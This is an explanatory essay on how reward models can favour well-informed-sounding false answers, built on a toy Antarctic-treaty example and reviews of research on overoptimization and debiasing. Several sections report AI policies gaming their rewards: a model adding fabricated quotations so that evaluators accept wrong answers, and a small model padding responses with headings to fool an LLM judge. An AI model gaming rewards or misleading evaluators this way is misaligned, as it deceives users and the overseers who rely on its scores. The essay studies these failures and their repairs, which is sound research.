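That knowledge may just be a strong association between "Rome" and "The Eternal City" in pretraining text. This association gives the right answer about Rome because most writers use the nickname correctly. A similar association could give the wrong answer about the Antarctic mining ban, because many texts that mention the ban and 2048 say it expires that year.

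Nikulkov's results on RewardBench 2 also suggest that much of the knowledge comes from pretraining. He trained ordinary reward models of several sizes on the same preference data. On the Factuality questions, the model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 40.2%, the 14-billion version 67.6% and the 32-billion version 72.6%. The shared preference data can't explain that increase. Larger models could be better at using what they know, but they also tend to retain more facts.

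His modified training raised the largest model's factuality score only from 72.6% to 73.7%. For that model, the training mostly made existing knowledge visible at earlier tokens and did little to improve its ability to choose true answers.

A developer could use the same method on answer C and look for a rise at "Madrid Protocol" and a fall at "expires". Because each score is a forecast of how the answer will end, the rise might mean that the name itself earns points, or only that answers that begin by naming the treaty usually turn out well. If the score then fell by less than it had risen, the model would have detected the error and still given the false answer a net gain.

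## What does a language model learn from such a reward?

A reward model affects users only when developers use its scores to select answers or train a policy. The answers users see then depend on both what the policy writes and how the reward model ranks it. The toy reward scores the false answer C, which names the Madrid Protocol, above the plain true answer B. It scores A, which is true and names the Protocol, above both.

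### Best-of-n on the four answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Suppose the language model writes A 2% of the time, B 50%, C 28% and D, the plain false answer, 20%. These shares are invented, like the toy scores. The model usually answers plainly, and it names the Protocol mostly when it repeats the myth.

From highest score to lowest, the order is A, C, B, D. Best-of-n therefore returns A whenever at least one of the n samples is A. It returns B only if every sample is B or D and at least one is B:

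P(A) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

P(B) = 0.70ⁿ − 0.20ⁿ

The share of true answers is the sum of the two. For n = 4, the first term is 1 − 0.922 = 0.078 and the second is 0.240 − 0.002 = 0.238, so about 32% of the selected answers are true. The same steps give the other rows:

| n | A selected | B selected | C selected | True answers | Average computed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 28% | 52% | 0.63 |
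| 4 | 8% | 24% | 68% | 32% | 1.19 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.3% | 72% | 28% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 73% | 1.69 |

The average score rises with every increase in n, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. But the share of true answers drops to a low of 21% at around n = 8 and doesn't rise back above 52% until n = 37. With a few samples, the policy usually produces at least one C but rarely an A. With 64 samples, an A appears 73% of the time and gets the highest score.

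### When the policy has no good answer to offer

The recovery at n = 64 depends entirely on the policy writing A 2% of the time. If it never writes A, and instead writes B 50% of the time, C 30% and D 20%, B is the only true answer left. Its share is still 0.70ⁿ − 0.20ⁿ, which falls steadily as n grows, to 24% at n = 4 and 0.3% at n = 16.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that this dependence on the policy is general. They measure how well a policy covers good answers with a number that, for a single ideal answer, is 1 divided by the probability that the policy writes it. For A, that is 1/0.02 = 50. They prove that, in the worst case, any method of selecting answers falls short of the ideal by at least

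¼ × √(coverage number × average squared error of the reward model)

If A's share fell from 2% to 0.5%, its coverage number would rise from 50 to 200 and this minimum shortfall would double, even if the reward model stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical size.

The toy example recovers at large n only because A has the highest score of anything the policy can write. A real policy can write far more than four answers. Suppose that 1% of the time it writes a fifth answer, E, which names both the Madrid Protocol and the Antarctic Treaty but repeats the myth. If each name adds 1.39 points, E scores 2.78 and beats A. Taking that 1% from D gives the last column:

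| n | True, if the policy writes A 2% of the time | True, if it never writes A | True, if it also writes E 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 32% | 24% | 30% |
| 16 | 28% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 64 | 73% | 0% | 38% |
| 256 | 99% | 0% | 8% |

The reward must also give truth some positive weight. With none, A and C would tie, and best-of-n would choose between them in proportion to how often the policy writes each. Only 2 in every 30 answers that name the Protocol are true, so the share of true answers would level off at about 7% as n grew. The weight can be small, though. In this example, 0.01 would work as well as 0.41, because either puts A first. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the answers, not on the size of the gaps between them.

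### Selecting answers from real models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used best-of-n in conversations with real people. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model that predicts how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. A chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most.

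When the researchers applied this selection to two Llama models they had trained for ordinary conversation, it moved opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points, added 1.15 factual claims per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Another language model with web search rated the accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

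Across all the experiments, conditions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. The falsehoods themselves probably did not persuade people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. The reward model seems to have favored replies full of information, and those replies were slightly less reliable. This resembles a reward for naming treaties, although this reward model learned from changes in opinion instead of preference pairs.

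Selection had less effect on models that companies had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

On questions with checkable answers, best-of-n usually does no harm. Gui and colleagues tested 13 trained reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general academic knowledge, instruction-following and code, with 32 answers to each question. They examined the highest-scoring eighth of answers because best-of-n draws mainly from the top of the ranking. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, these answers were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer.

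All six exceptions involved writing code. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 points at n = 32. With three others, it started falling at n = 2 and dropped by 7.6 to 17.1 points. These results are reassuring about general knowledge up to 32 samples. But none of the five tasks involves writing free prose about a popular myth, which often combines well-informed wording with a false claim.

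### How training separates the name from the truth

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes how often it writes each answer. With a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, like the one used for InstructGPT, the ideal result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the score, and β increases as the penalty weakens. In the toy example, e^r is 6 for A, 1.5 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. The share of true answers falls from 52% to 40% at β = 1 and 25% at β = 3, then rises to 65% at β = 8. Best-of-n also gets worse before it gets better.

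The size of the weight on truth now also matters. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.41, only 7% of answers at β = 8 would be true. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

In real training, however, a language model learns habits that carry over from one question to another. If it learned to name the treaty in every answer, B would become A and D would become C. The share of true answers would stay at 52%, but every false answer would look better informed.

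That habit is also easier to learn than correcting a claim, because it requires no knowledge of the treaty's terms. The policy can learn to correct the date only if it writes the right one at least occasionally, and even then the correction adds only 0.41 points to the reward.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this kind of breakdown. They count a proxy for the true goal as reasonable if the two are correlated across the starting policy's behavior. Hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy makes the policy do worse on the true goal than it did at the start. They found this in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF.

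A reward can pass the correlation test overall but fail it on a particular question. For the toy policy's answers about 2048, the correlation between score and truth is −0.32, because the policy usually names the Protocol when its answer is wrong. In the earlier example, half the answers are true, and 60% of the true answers but only 20% of the false ones name the right treaty. Best-of-4 with the same toy reward raises the share of true answers in that example from 50% to 86%. A developer who measured average results over many questions like that could see accuracy improve and miss the loss on the 2048 question.

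*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to describe two ways a correlation can fail. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and training may push the policy past it. Or length and quality may share a cause, such as how much the writer knows, so adding words doesn't improve quality. Naming a treaty fits the second case because it doesn't make a writer knowledgeable.

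### Overoptimization since 2022

Gao and colleagues also made the first careful measurements of how far developers can optimize a policy against a reward model before quality falls, an effect they called overoptimization. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

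The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the curve was

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and β has a different meaning from the one above. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the policy's choice of answers has changed. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.17 for n = 64. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is back where it started. The researchers fitted the formula to results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

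Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

They could not find a simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

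√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. Allowing the policy to drift further than the data supports adds nothing and risks overoptimization.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, choosing the best n each time. For their smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak for that model. Tests on two larger reward models with noise-free labels did favor it. The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is much stronger, because a straight line explained only 57.1% of the variation.

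Both studies measure quality with another reward model, the gold model. If the gold model gave points for treaty names, learning to write C instead of B would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Did training teach a model to mislead people?

A policy that learned to make its false answers look better informed would win more approval without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this result with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

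One of their tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each program. They were not told whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

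| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

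Accuracy barely changed. In one example about funding for academic journals, the model gave the same wrong answer before and after training, but the trained version added a quotation with named researchers and figures in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues describe the quotation as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. The toy reward encourages much the same behavior, with a treaty's name instead of numbers and researchers' names.

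While trying to build on this work, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026) found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage.

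In this set-up, the policy usually could not produce the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it. When Fluri and colleagues repeated the training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, though an argument could still earn points by sounding convincing.

They then gave the whole passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing and did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but the small decline in the original experiment may have had another cause.

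The original researchers replied that they had chosen the limits deliberately. They argued that people checking a model's work often lack time to read a long source, that earlier studies had also withheld the passage from judges, and that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. Fluri and colleagues answer that the 2024 paper never mentioned these choices and presented its training as standard practice.

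The criticism is right that a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally show it the document. Doing so in the corrected experiment made the model more accurate, so the original results are not good evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

The human results still support the narrower claim that people accepted more wrong answers from models trained with a reward that could not check the answers. Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they retrained the models in only one of the three set-ups. They also do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

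The flawed experiment may be the better guide to the question about 2048, because a reward model scoring an answer about Antarctica normally has no copy of the Protocol, just as the reward model in the experiment had no passage. If neither the reward model nor the policy learned the answer in pretraining, the reward depends mainly on how well informed the answer sounds.

### A judge that rewarded headings

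Giving the grader the right answer doesn't always solve the problem. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident during a series of 16 training runs. In one run, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The reward came from an LLM judge, not a trained reward model. GPT-4o compared each response with the correct answer and marked it right or wrong.

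Su also tracked performance on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that the model never saw in training. After about 400 steps, the share of responses that GPT-4o marked correct jumped from around 5% to around 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, that share was lower, at 31.3%. Only 6.7% of the responses contained the correct answer, compared with 8.0% of the untrained model's responses.

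The answer check was a simple text match, so it could miss a correct answer phrased unusually. This can't explain much of the gap, because other models in the series didn't show a similar one. The judge was also consistent, scoring the same SimpleQA responses between 32% and 34% in all five gradings.

The policy had learned to write longer responses with headings, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context:". To test whether this style raised the judge's scores, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to other models' responses without changing their answers. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. However, GPT-4o might have corrected some answers while reformatting them, and Su did not report how many rewritten responses contained the correct answer.

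Su then replaced the judge's long prompt with five lines asking only whether the two answers meant the same thing, and did not see the problem again over many later runs. The problem had originally appeared in only one run of 16, so it shows what can happen but gives little evidence of how often. Even when given the correct answer, the judge marked wrong responses as right, and the policy learned the style that caused this.

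### How a rewarded word spreads

Training can also spread words well beyond the setting where they earned points. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors.

The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward for a playful style. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problems without those words, though no one had meant to reward them. OpenAI doesn't say whether a trained reward model or an LLM judge produced the scores.

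The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks that the habit carried over and that later training on some of the model's own responses reinforced it. The company found many goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit.

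These words had nothing to do with factual accuracy, but the same process could make a model mention treaties, agencies or studies more often. Users and employees noticed the goblins because they were out of place, whereas "Madrid Protocol" would look normal in an answer about Antarctica. A developer would therefore have to count how often such names appear before and after training, and check whether answers containing them are still as likely to be true.

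## Can the preference for keywords be removed?

Developers can usually reduce the preference for keywords. Researchers have changed the pairs of answers a reward model learns from, the way it learns from them, and the output layer of finished models. These changes have made reward models less sensitive to some misleading cues. They work less well when a cue is sometimes useful, and most of them don't teach the model that mining is banned in Antarctica.

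### Adding pairs in which the name loses

The most direct fix is to add training pairs in which the preferred answer is true but doesn't name the treaty, and the rejected answer names the treaty but is false, such as B over C.

Suppose the training data contain 100 pairs that differ only in the name and 100 that differ only in truth, with the same 80% and 60% preferences as before. A developer adds k pairs in which someone who has read the Protocol chose B over C. If n is the weight on the name and t the weight on truth, the loss is lowest where

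100 × (0.8 − σ(n)) = k × σ(n − t)

100 × (σ(t) − 0.6) = k × σ(n − t)

Here σ(n − t) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers C, so the added pairs have the most influence while the model still ranks them wrongly. The solutions are:

| B-over-C pairs added | Weight on the name | Weight on truth | B's lead over C | Weight on the name if the model can't recognize the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
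| 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 | −0.98 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.55 | 1.24 | −0.41 |

With twenty added pairs, B and C score the same. The weight on truth also rises because the new labels come from someone who knows the answer.

The last column describes a reward model with no information about whether the ban expires. It can fit the new pairs only by giving the treaty's name fewer points. After 60 pairs the name is worth nothing, and after 100 the model penalizes it. The model then scores B above C, but it also scores D, a false answer that doesn't name the treaty, above A, a true answer that does.

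In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried this repair on real reward models. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they used GPT-4o to produce pairs of answers to 100 questions. The answers in each pair differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

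Jargon is the feature most like a treaty's name. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. Under the toy formula, that preference would justify a weight of only 0.18, so the reward models' strong preference for jargon must also have had other sources, such as features that often accompany jargon.

To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, kept that answer labelled as rejected, and trained the models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon, 22.8 for vagueness and 3.4 for length. Their average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

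However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The models had not favored those two features more than people did, so the new pairs made the models favor them too little, as in the last row of the table. Across all five features, disagreement fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The developer also has to think of each cue in advance. For the question about 2048, the list might include "Madrid Protocol", "Antarctic Treaty", "Article 25", dates, statistics and quotations from officials. If the effects of ten cues simply add up, ten sets of pairs would cover them, but if the cues affect one another, the pairs may have to cover as many as 1,024 combinations. The developer also can't know when the list is complete. Few developers, for instance, would have listed the triple spaces between words that the automatic search described earlier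 found.

### Repairs that need no list of cues

One alternative is to list the qualities that should matter, which may be a shorter list. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash name such qualities, including factuality, and then rewrite answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time. They also placed pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labeled them as ties, to teach the reward model not to reward style alone.

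This raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. A version that compares two answers directly also did better than an earlier fix on 21 of 23 wording and format changes from reWordBench.

The method still depends on the accuracy of Gemini's output. A language model that had learned the 2048 myth could change answer A into answer C and label the change an improvement. The tied pairs also may not help much with treaty names. They train the reward model to give no credit for "Madrid Protocol" when the question is about cooking, where the name is irrelevant, but not when the question is about Antarctica.

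A second approach looks for shortcuts while the reward model is training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use fixed rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from the chosen answer in a pair, then measure how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. A large change suggests that the model is relying on surface features, so the pair counts for less in the loss:

weight of pair = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

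The sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the ranking reverses. The method recomputes it throughout training.

Suppose such a rule could delete the treaty's name. If only the chosen answer contains the name, deleting it changes that answer's lead by n, so the pair gets a weight of 1 − n. Pairs in which the plain answer won keep their full weight. The two groups balance when 4(1 − n) = eⁿ, so n is about 0.56 instead of 1.39. If the weight on truth stayed at 0.41, C would still beat B, but by only 0.15 points.

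On the Hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, surface features are a poor guide to the better answer. DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model on this part from 41.3% to 50.0%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model rose from below chance to chance. Accuracy on the Easy part stayed about the same. When Liu and colleagues computed the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on the Hard part fell to 38.5%.

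The real rules are designed to preserve an answer's content, so they would probably leave "Madrid Protocol" in place. Paraphrase tests are a weak check for treaty names for the same reason.

The third approach trains a language model to find the reward model's mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) rewards the language model for answers that the reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The researchers add about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as rejected examples, each paired with an ordinary answer as the chosen one. They then retrain the reward model from scratch and search for mistakes again.

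The attacks exposed weaknesses in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Their peak quality was only slightly higher in the simulated tests, so the main benefit was a delay in reward hacking. The whole process took 672 hours of GPU time instead of 224.

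Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss answers that every reward model involved scores too highly. Answers that name a treaty could easily be among them. If both reward models learned from similar votes and both give 1.39 points for the name, both will score C highly, and the attacking policy won't be rewarded for writing it.

### Separating causes from cues

Yang and colleagues keep the pairs but change what the reward model learns from them. Their method, CausalRM, divides the hidden state into two shorter codes. One is meant to hold everything that should affect the reward, and the output layer uses only that code. The other is meant to hold the rest, such as length and style.

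Several terms in the loss enforce this division. The first is the usual preference loss, computed from the causal code. A second penalizes that code for holding more information than it needs. A third requires the two codes together to rebuild the original hidden state, so the network can't discard what it leaves out of the causal code. Finally, an extra output layer is trained to predict the preferred answer from the non-causal code, while the rest of the network is trained to make that prediction fail.

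The method improved accuracy on most of the tests. On pairs from TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 58.5% with a standard reward model to 66.2% with the method. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless collection, which also supplied the training data, it rose from 70.6% to 72.3%.

In another experiment, the researchers planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. At test time they added it to 30% of all answers, regardless of which was better. Compared with training on clean data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on the helpful-and-harmless tests, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

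CausalRM evidently gave the planted phrase little weight, but it is unclear why. The preference labels are its only evidence about what should affect the reward, and the phrase predicted those labels well. When only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was chosen 94% of the time. A method that keeps whatever predicts the labels should have kept the phrase, so the training objective alone doesn't explain the result.

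The same question is harder to answer for a treaty's name. By this standard, a name that sways raters belongs in the causal code, but it is evidence of accuracy on some questions and perhaps not on the one about 2048. The network would have to classify the name differently for different questions, and it couldn't learn how from the preference labels of raters who can't check the answers.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a method can recover the factors that should affect the reward from the data, even without a proxy for the spurious ones. The proof assumes that text arises from hidden factors of these two kinds. A treaty's name is hard to assign to either kind, because it can make an answer more useful but can also make a false answer more convincing.

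### Editing a finished reward model

Repairs to a finished model are much cheaper than retraining. Besides the residual correction described earlier, developers can remove a direction from the hidden state. Fein and colleagues estimate the direction by averaging the hidden states of answers with a feature, subtracting the average for answers without it, and scaling the result to length 1. If p is that direction and h the hidden state, the correction is

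corrected h = h − (p·h)p

This reduced the reward models' biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Combining the corrections lowered the five reward models' average accuracy on that benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length correction also slightly raised best-of-64 accuracy on school mathematics problems, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

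The method did not work well on two biases. The first was a preference for agreeing with the user. The researchers couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The second was a tendency to score answers by how closely their style resembles that of particular language models. Its effect was small on average, but Fein and colleagues expect it to be hard to remove because style is closely tied to content.

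Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. One correction targeted the reward models' preference for statements of confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which had apparently already been favoring confidence more when the answer was correct.

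No one seems to have tested this correction on treaty names, but the toy weights show what could go wrong. If the directions for the name and for truth have a cosine of c, removing the name's direction leaves truth with a weight of

0.41 − 1.39c

With a cosine of only 0.3, the correction would remove nearly all of the reward for being right, along with the bonus for the name.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit the output layer's weights w instead of the hidden state. They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a version of it containing one kind of flaw. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two of the 13 kinds of flaw, invented court cases and extra citations that don't support the answer, are close to the Antarctica example.

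Before any repair, six of the eight reward models preferred the good answer to the one with invented cases at least 83% of the time. The other two did so only 34% and 44% of the time. So most of the models did not simply reward anything that looked like a legal source, though other differences between the answers may have helped them. In the pair the researchers print, the answer with the invented case also leaves out advice to file a court response on time and to attend hearings.

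To repair a reward model, the method takes the three or four professional kinds of flaw it handles worst and finds the training pairs that fooled it. For each kind, it averages the difference between the hidden states of the flawed and good answers. It then subtracts the part of w that lies along these directions:

new w = w − αPw

P selects the part of w along the chosen directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted flaws, although the figures in their main table average 24.0. The edit worked better than further training on the same flawed pairs for all eight models. On the other kinds of flaw, accuracy rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for three.

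An α of 1 would remove the reward for these directions, but the researchers chose a value between 1.1 and 2.5 for every model, which turns the reward into a penalty. At α = 1.25, a bonus of 1.39 points would become a penalty of 0.35. The penalty works on this benchmark, where the version with the extra citations is always worse. A developer would also need to test pairs where the citation is correct and useful.

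The researchers also tested whether these flaws come from a general preference for polished style. They estimated a style direction from the longest and shortest good answers. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the part of the flaw directions unrelated to style raised it by 5.3 points, while removing the full flaw directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that reward hacking arises from several directions acting together and can't be explained by isolated surface cues alone.

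Correcting style alone isn't enough, but the results don't prove that the features interact. A ranking changes only when the flawed answer loses its whole lead. If that lead is 1 point and each of two corrections removes 0.6, neither changes the ranking alone, but both together do, even though their effects simply add. Whether or not the features interact, removing the treaty-name cue alone may leave many rankings unchanged because other cues still support the false answer. Liu and colleagues did not train policies with the edited reward models, so the effect on chatbots' answers is unknown.

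### Facts the reward model does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, address gaps in the reward model's knowledge. They trained reward models to give correct answers a 1 and incorrect answers a 0. For questions familiar to the underlying language model, half the training answers were correct. For unfamiliar questions, the answers were all correct in one training set and all incorrect in another.

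On new questions, scores moved closer to 1 in the first case and to 0 in the second as the subject became less familiar. When a reward model can't distinguish true answers from false ones, it seems to default to the typical label for the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

Developers can therefore control which way the reward model errs on claims it can't assess. High scores for these claims train the policy to make more of them, while low scores train it to leave them out, which loses some detail but adds no falsehoods.

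Kang and colleagues produce this second kind, which they call conservative, by training the reward model on answers written by the same language model it is built from. On unfamiliar subjects, that language model mostly writes false statements, so most of the labels are low. An automatic checker that consults documents assigned the labels, giving 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one. Including a claim therefore raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true.

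They compared this conservative reward model with one trained on answers from GPT-3.5, which has learned facts the smaller model hasn't. On unfamiliar subjects, the GPT-3.5 version greatly overestimated the reward, while the conservative one did not. Policies trained with the two wrote biographies and plot summaries with about the same number of true facts, but the conservative policies included far fewer false ones. For a little-known film, the conservative policy wrote only that it is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine, while a model trained just to imitate reference texts added details, some of them false.

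This approach handles ignorance better than any fix that targets cues. It would help with an obscure treaty, where both the plain claim and the well-informed one would score low. It may not help with the 2048 question, because the myth is familiar to a reward model whose training data often repeated it, and the model could score C highly without guessing.

### When the name is worth nothing

Suppose one of these repairs reduces the weight on the treaty's name to zero and changes nothing else. The toy reward becomes r = 0.41 × T. B now scores higher than C, but only by 0.41 points, because the repair has not increased the weight on truth. The predicted chance that a rater prefers B is therefore 60%.

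What happens next depends on what the reward model has encoded about the ban. The table applies best-of-4 to the same policy as before, which writes a true answer 52% of the time:

| What the reward model has encoded | True answers when the name is worth 1.39 | True answers when the name is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The ban continues (truth adds 0.41) | 32% | 95% |
| Nothing about the ban (truth adds 0) | 22% | 52% |
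| The ban expires in 2048 (truth subtracts 0.41) | 9% | 7% |

Removing the cue nearly solves the problem in the first row, because best-of-n requires only the right ranking. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap, so with the formula used earlier and β = 1, the share of true answers would rise only from 52% to 62%.

In the second row, the repair stops the reward model from favoring false answers, but its selection is then no better than chance. In the third, removing the name makes the result slightly worse, because A loses the points that had sometimes let it win. A developer can move a reward model from either of these rows to the first only by supplying the missing fact, through better training data or access to a source that contains it.

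## Can a reward check the facts instead?

Developers can supply the missing fact by having the reward compare each answer with a correct reference answer, evidence from a search, or a list of points that a good answer must make. Another design checks the language model's hidden states for signs that a claim is false. All four designs can score the plain true answer B above the false answer C, but each also gives the policy a new way to earn points without being more accurate.

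### Comparing with a reference answer

An ordinary reward model scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer itself. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a reward model that also uses a reference answer. POLAR gives higher scores to answers that match the reference more closely.

POLAR's training has two stages. In the first, language models continue passages of ordinary text. For each passage, one model writes two continuations, X₁ and X₂, and a different model writes a third, Y. The loss teaches POLAR to recognize which two have the same author:

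loss = −log σ(r(X₁, X₂) − r(X₁, Y))

In the second stage, people rank three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer is the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

The first stage doesn't directly teach POLAR to compare facts, because two continuations from one model can contradict each other about a date and still count as a match. POLAR has to learn mainly from the human rankings in the second stage that such a contradiction matters.

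Suppose the reference is answer A, "Under the Madrid Protocol, the ban continues after 2048 unless countries change it." B has the same word as A in 11 of 13 positions, and C in 10. A reward that only counted matching words would put B barely ahead of C. It would also score C far above "No, there is no end date", which is correct but shares almost no words with A. POLAR would reliably catch the error in C only if it had learned that replacing "continues" with "expires" matters more than other changes in wording. If the reference repeated the 2048 myth, C would match it better than B.

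An experiment with the language model InternLM3-8B suggests that references do help with factual knowledge. Dou and colleagues trained it with three reward models of 7 billion parameters:

| Reward model | Knowledge benchmarks | All 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reference | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| With a reference | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| With a reference and the first training stage (POLAR) | 64.5 | 63.2 |

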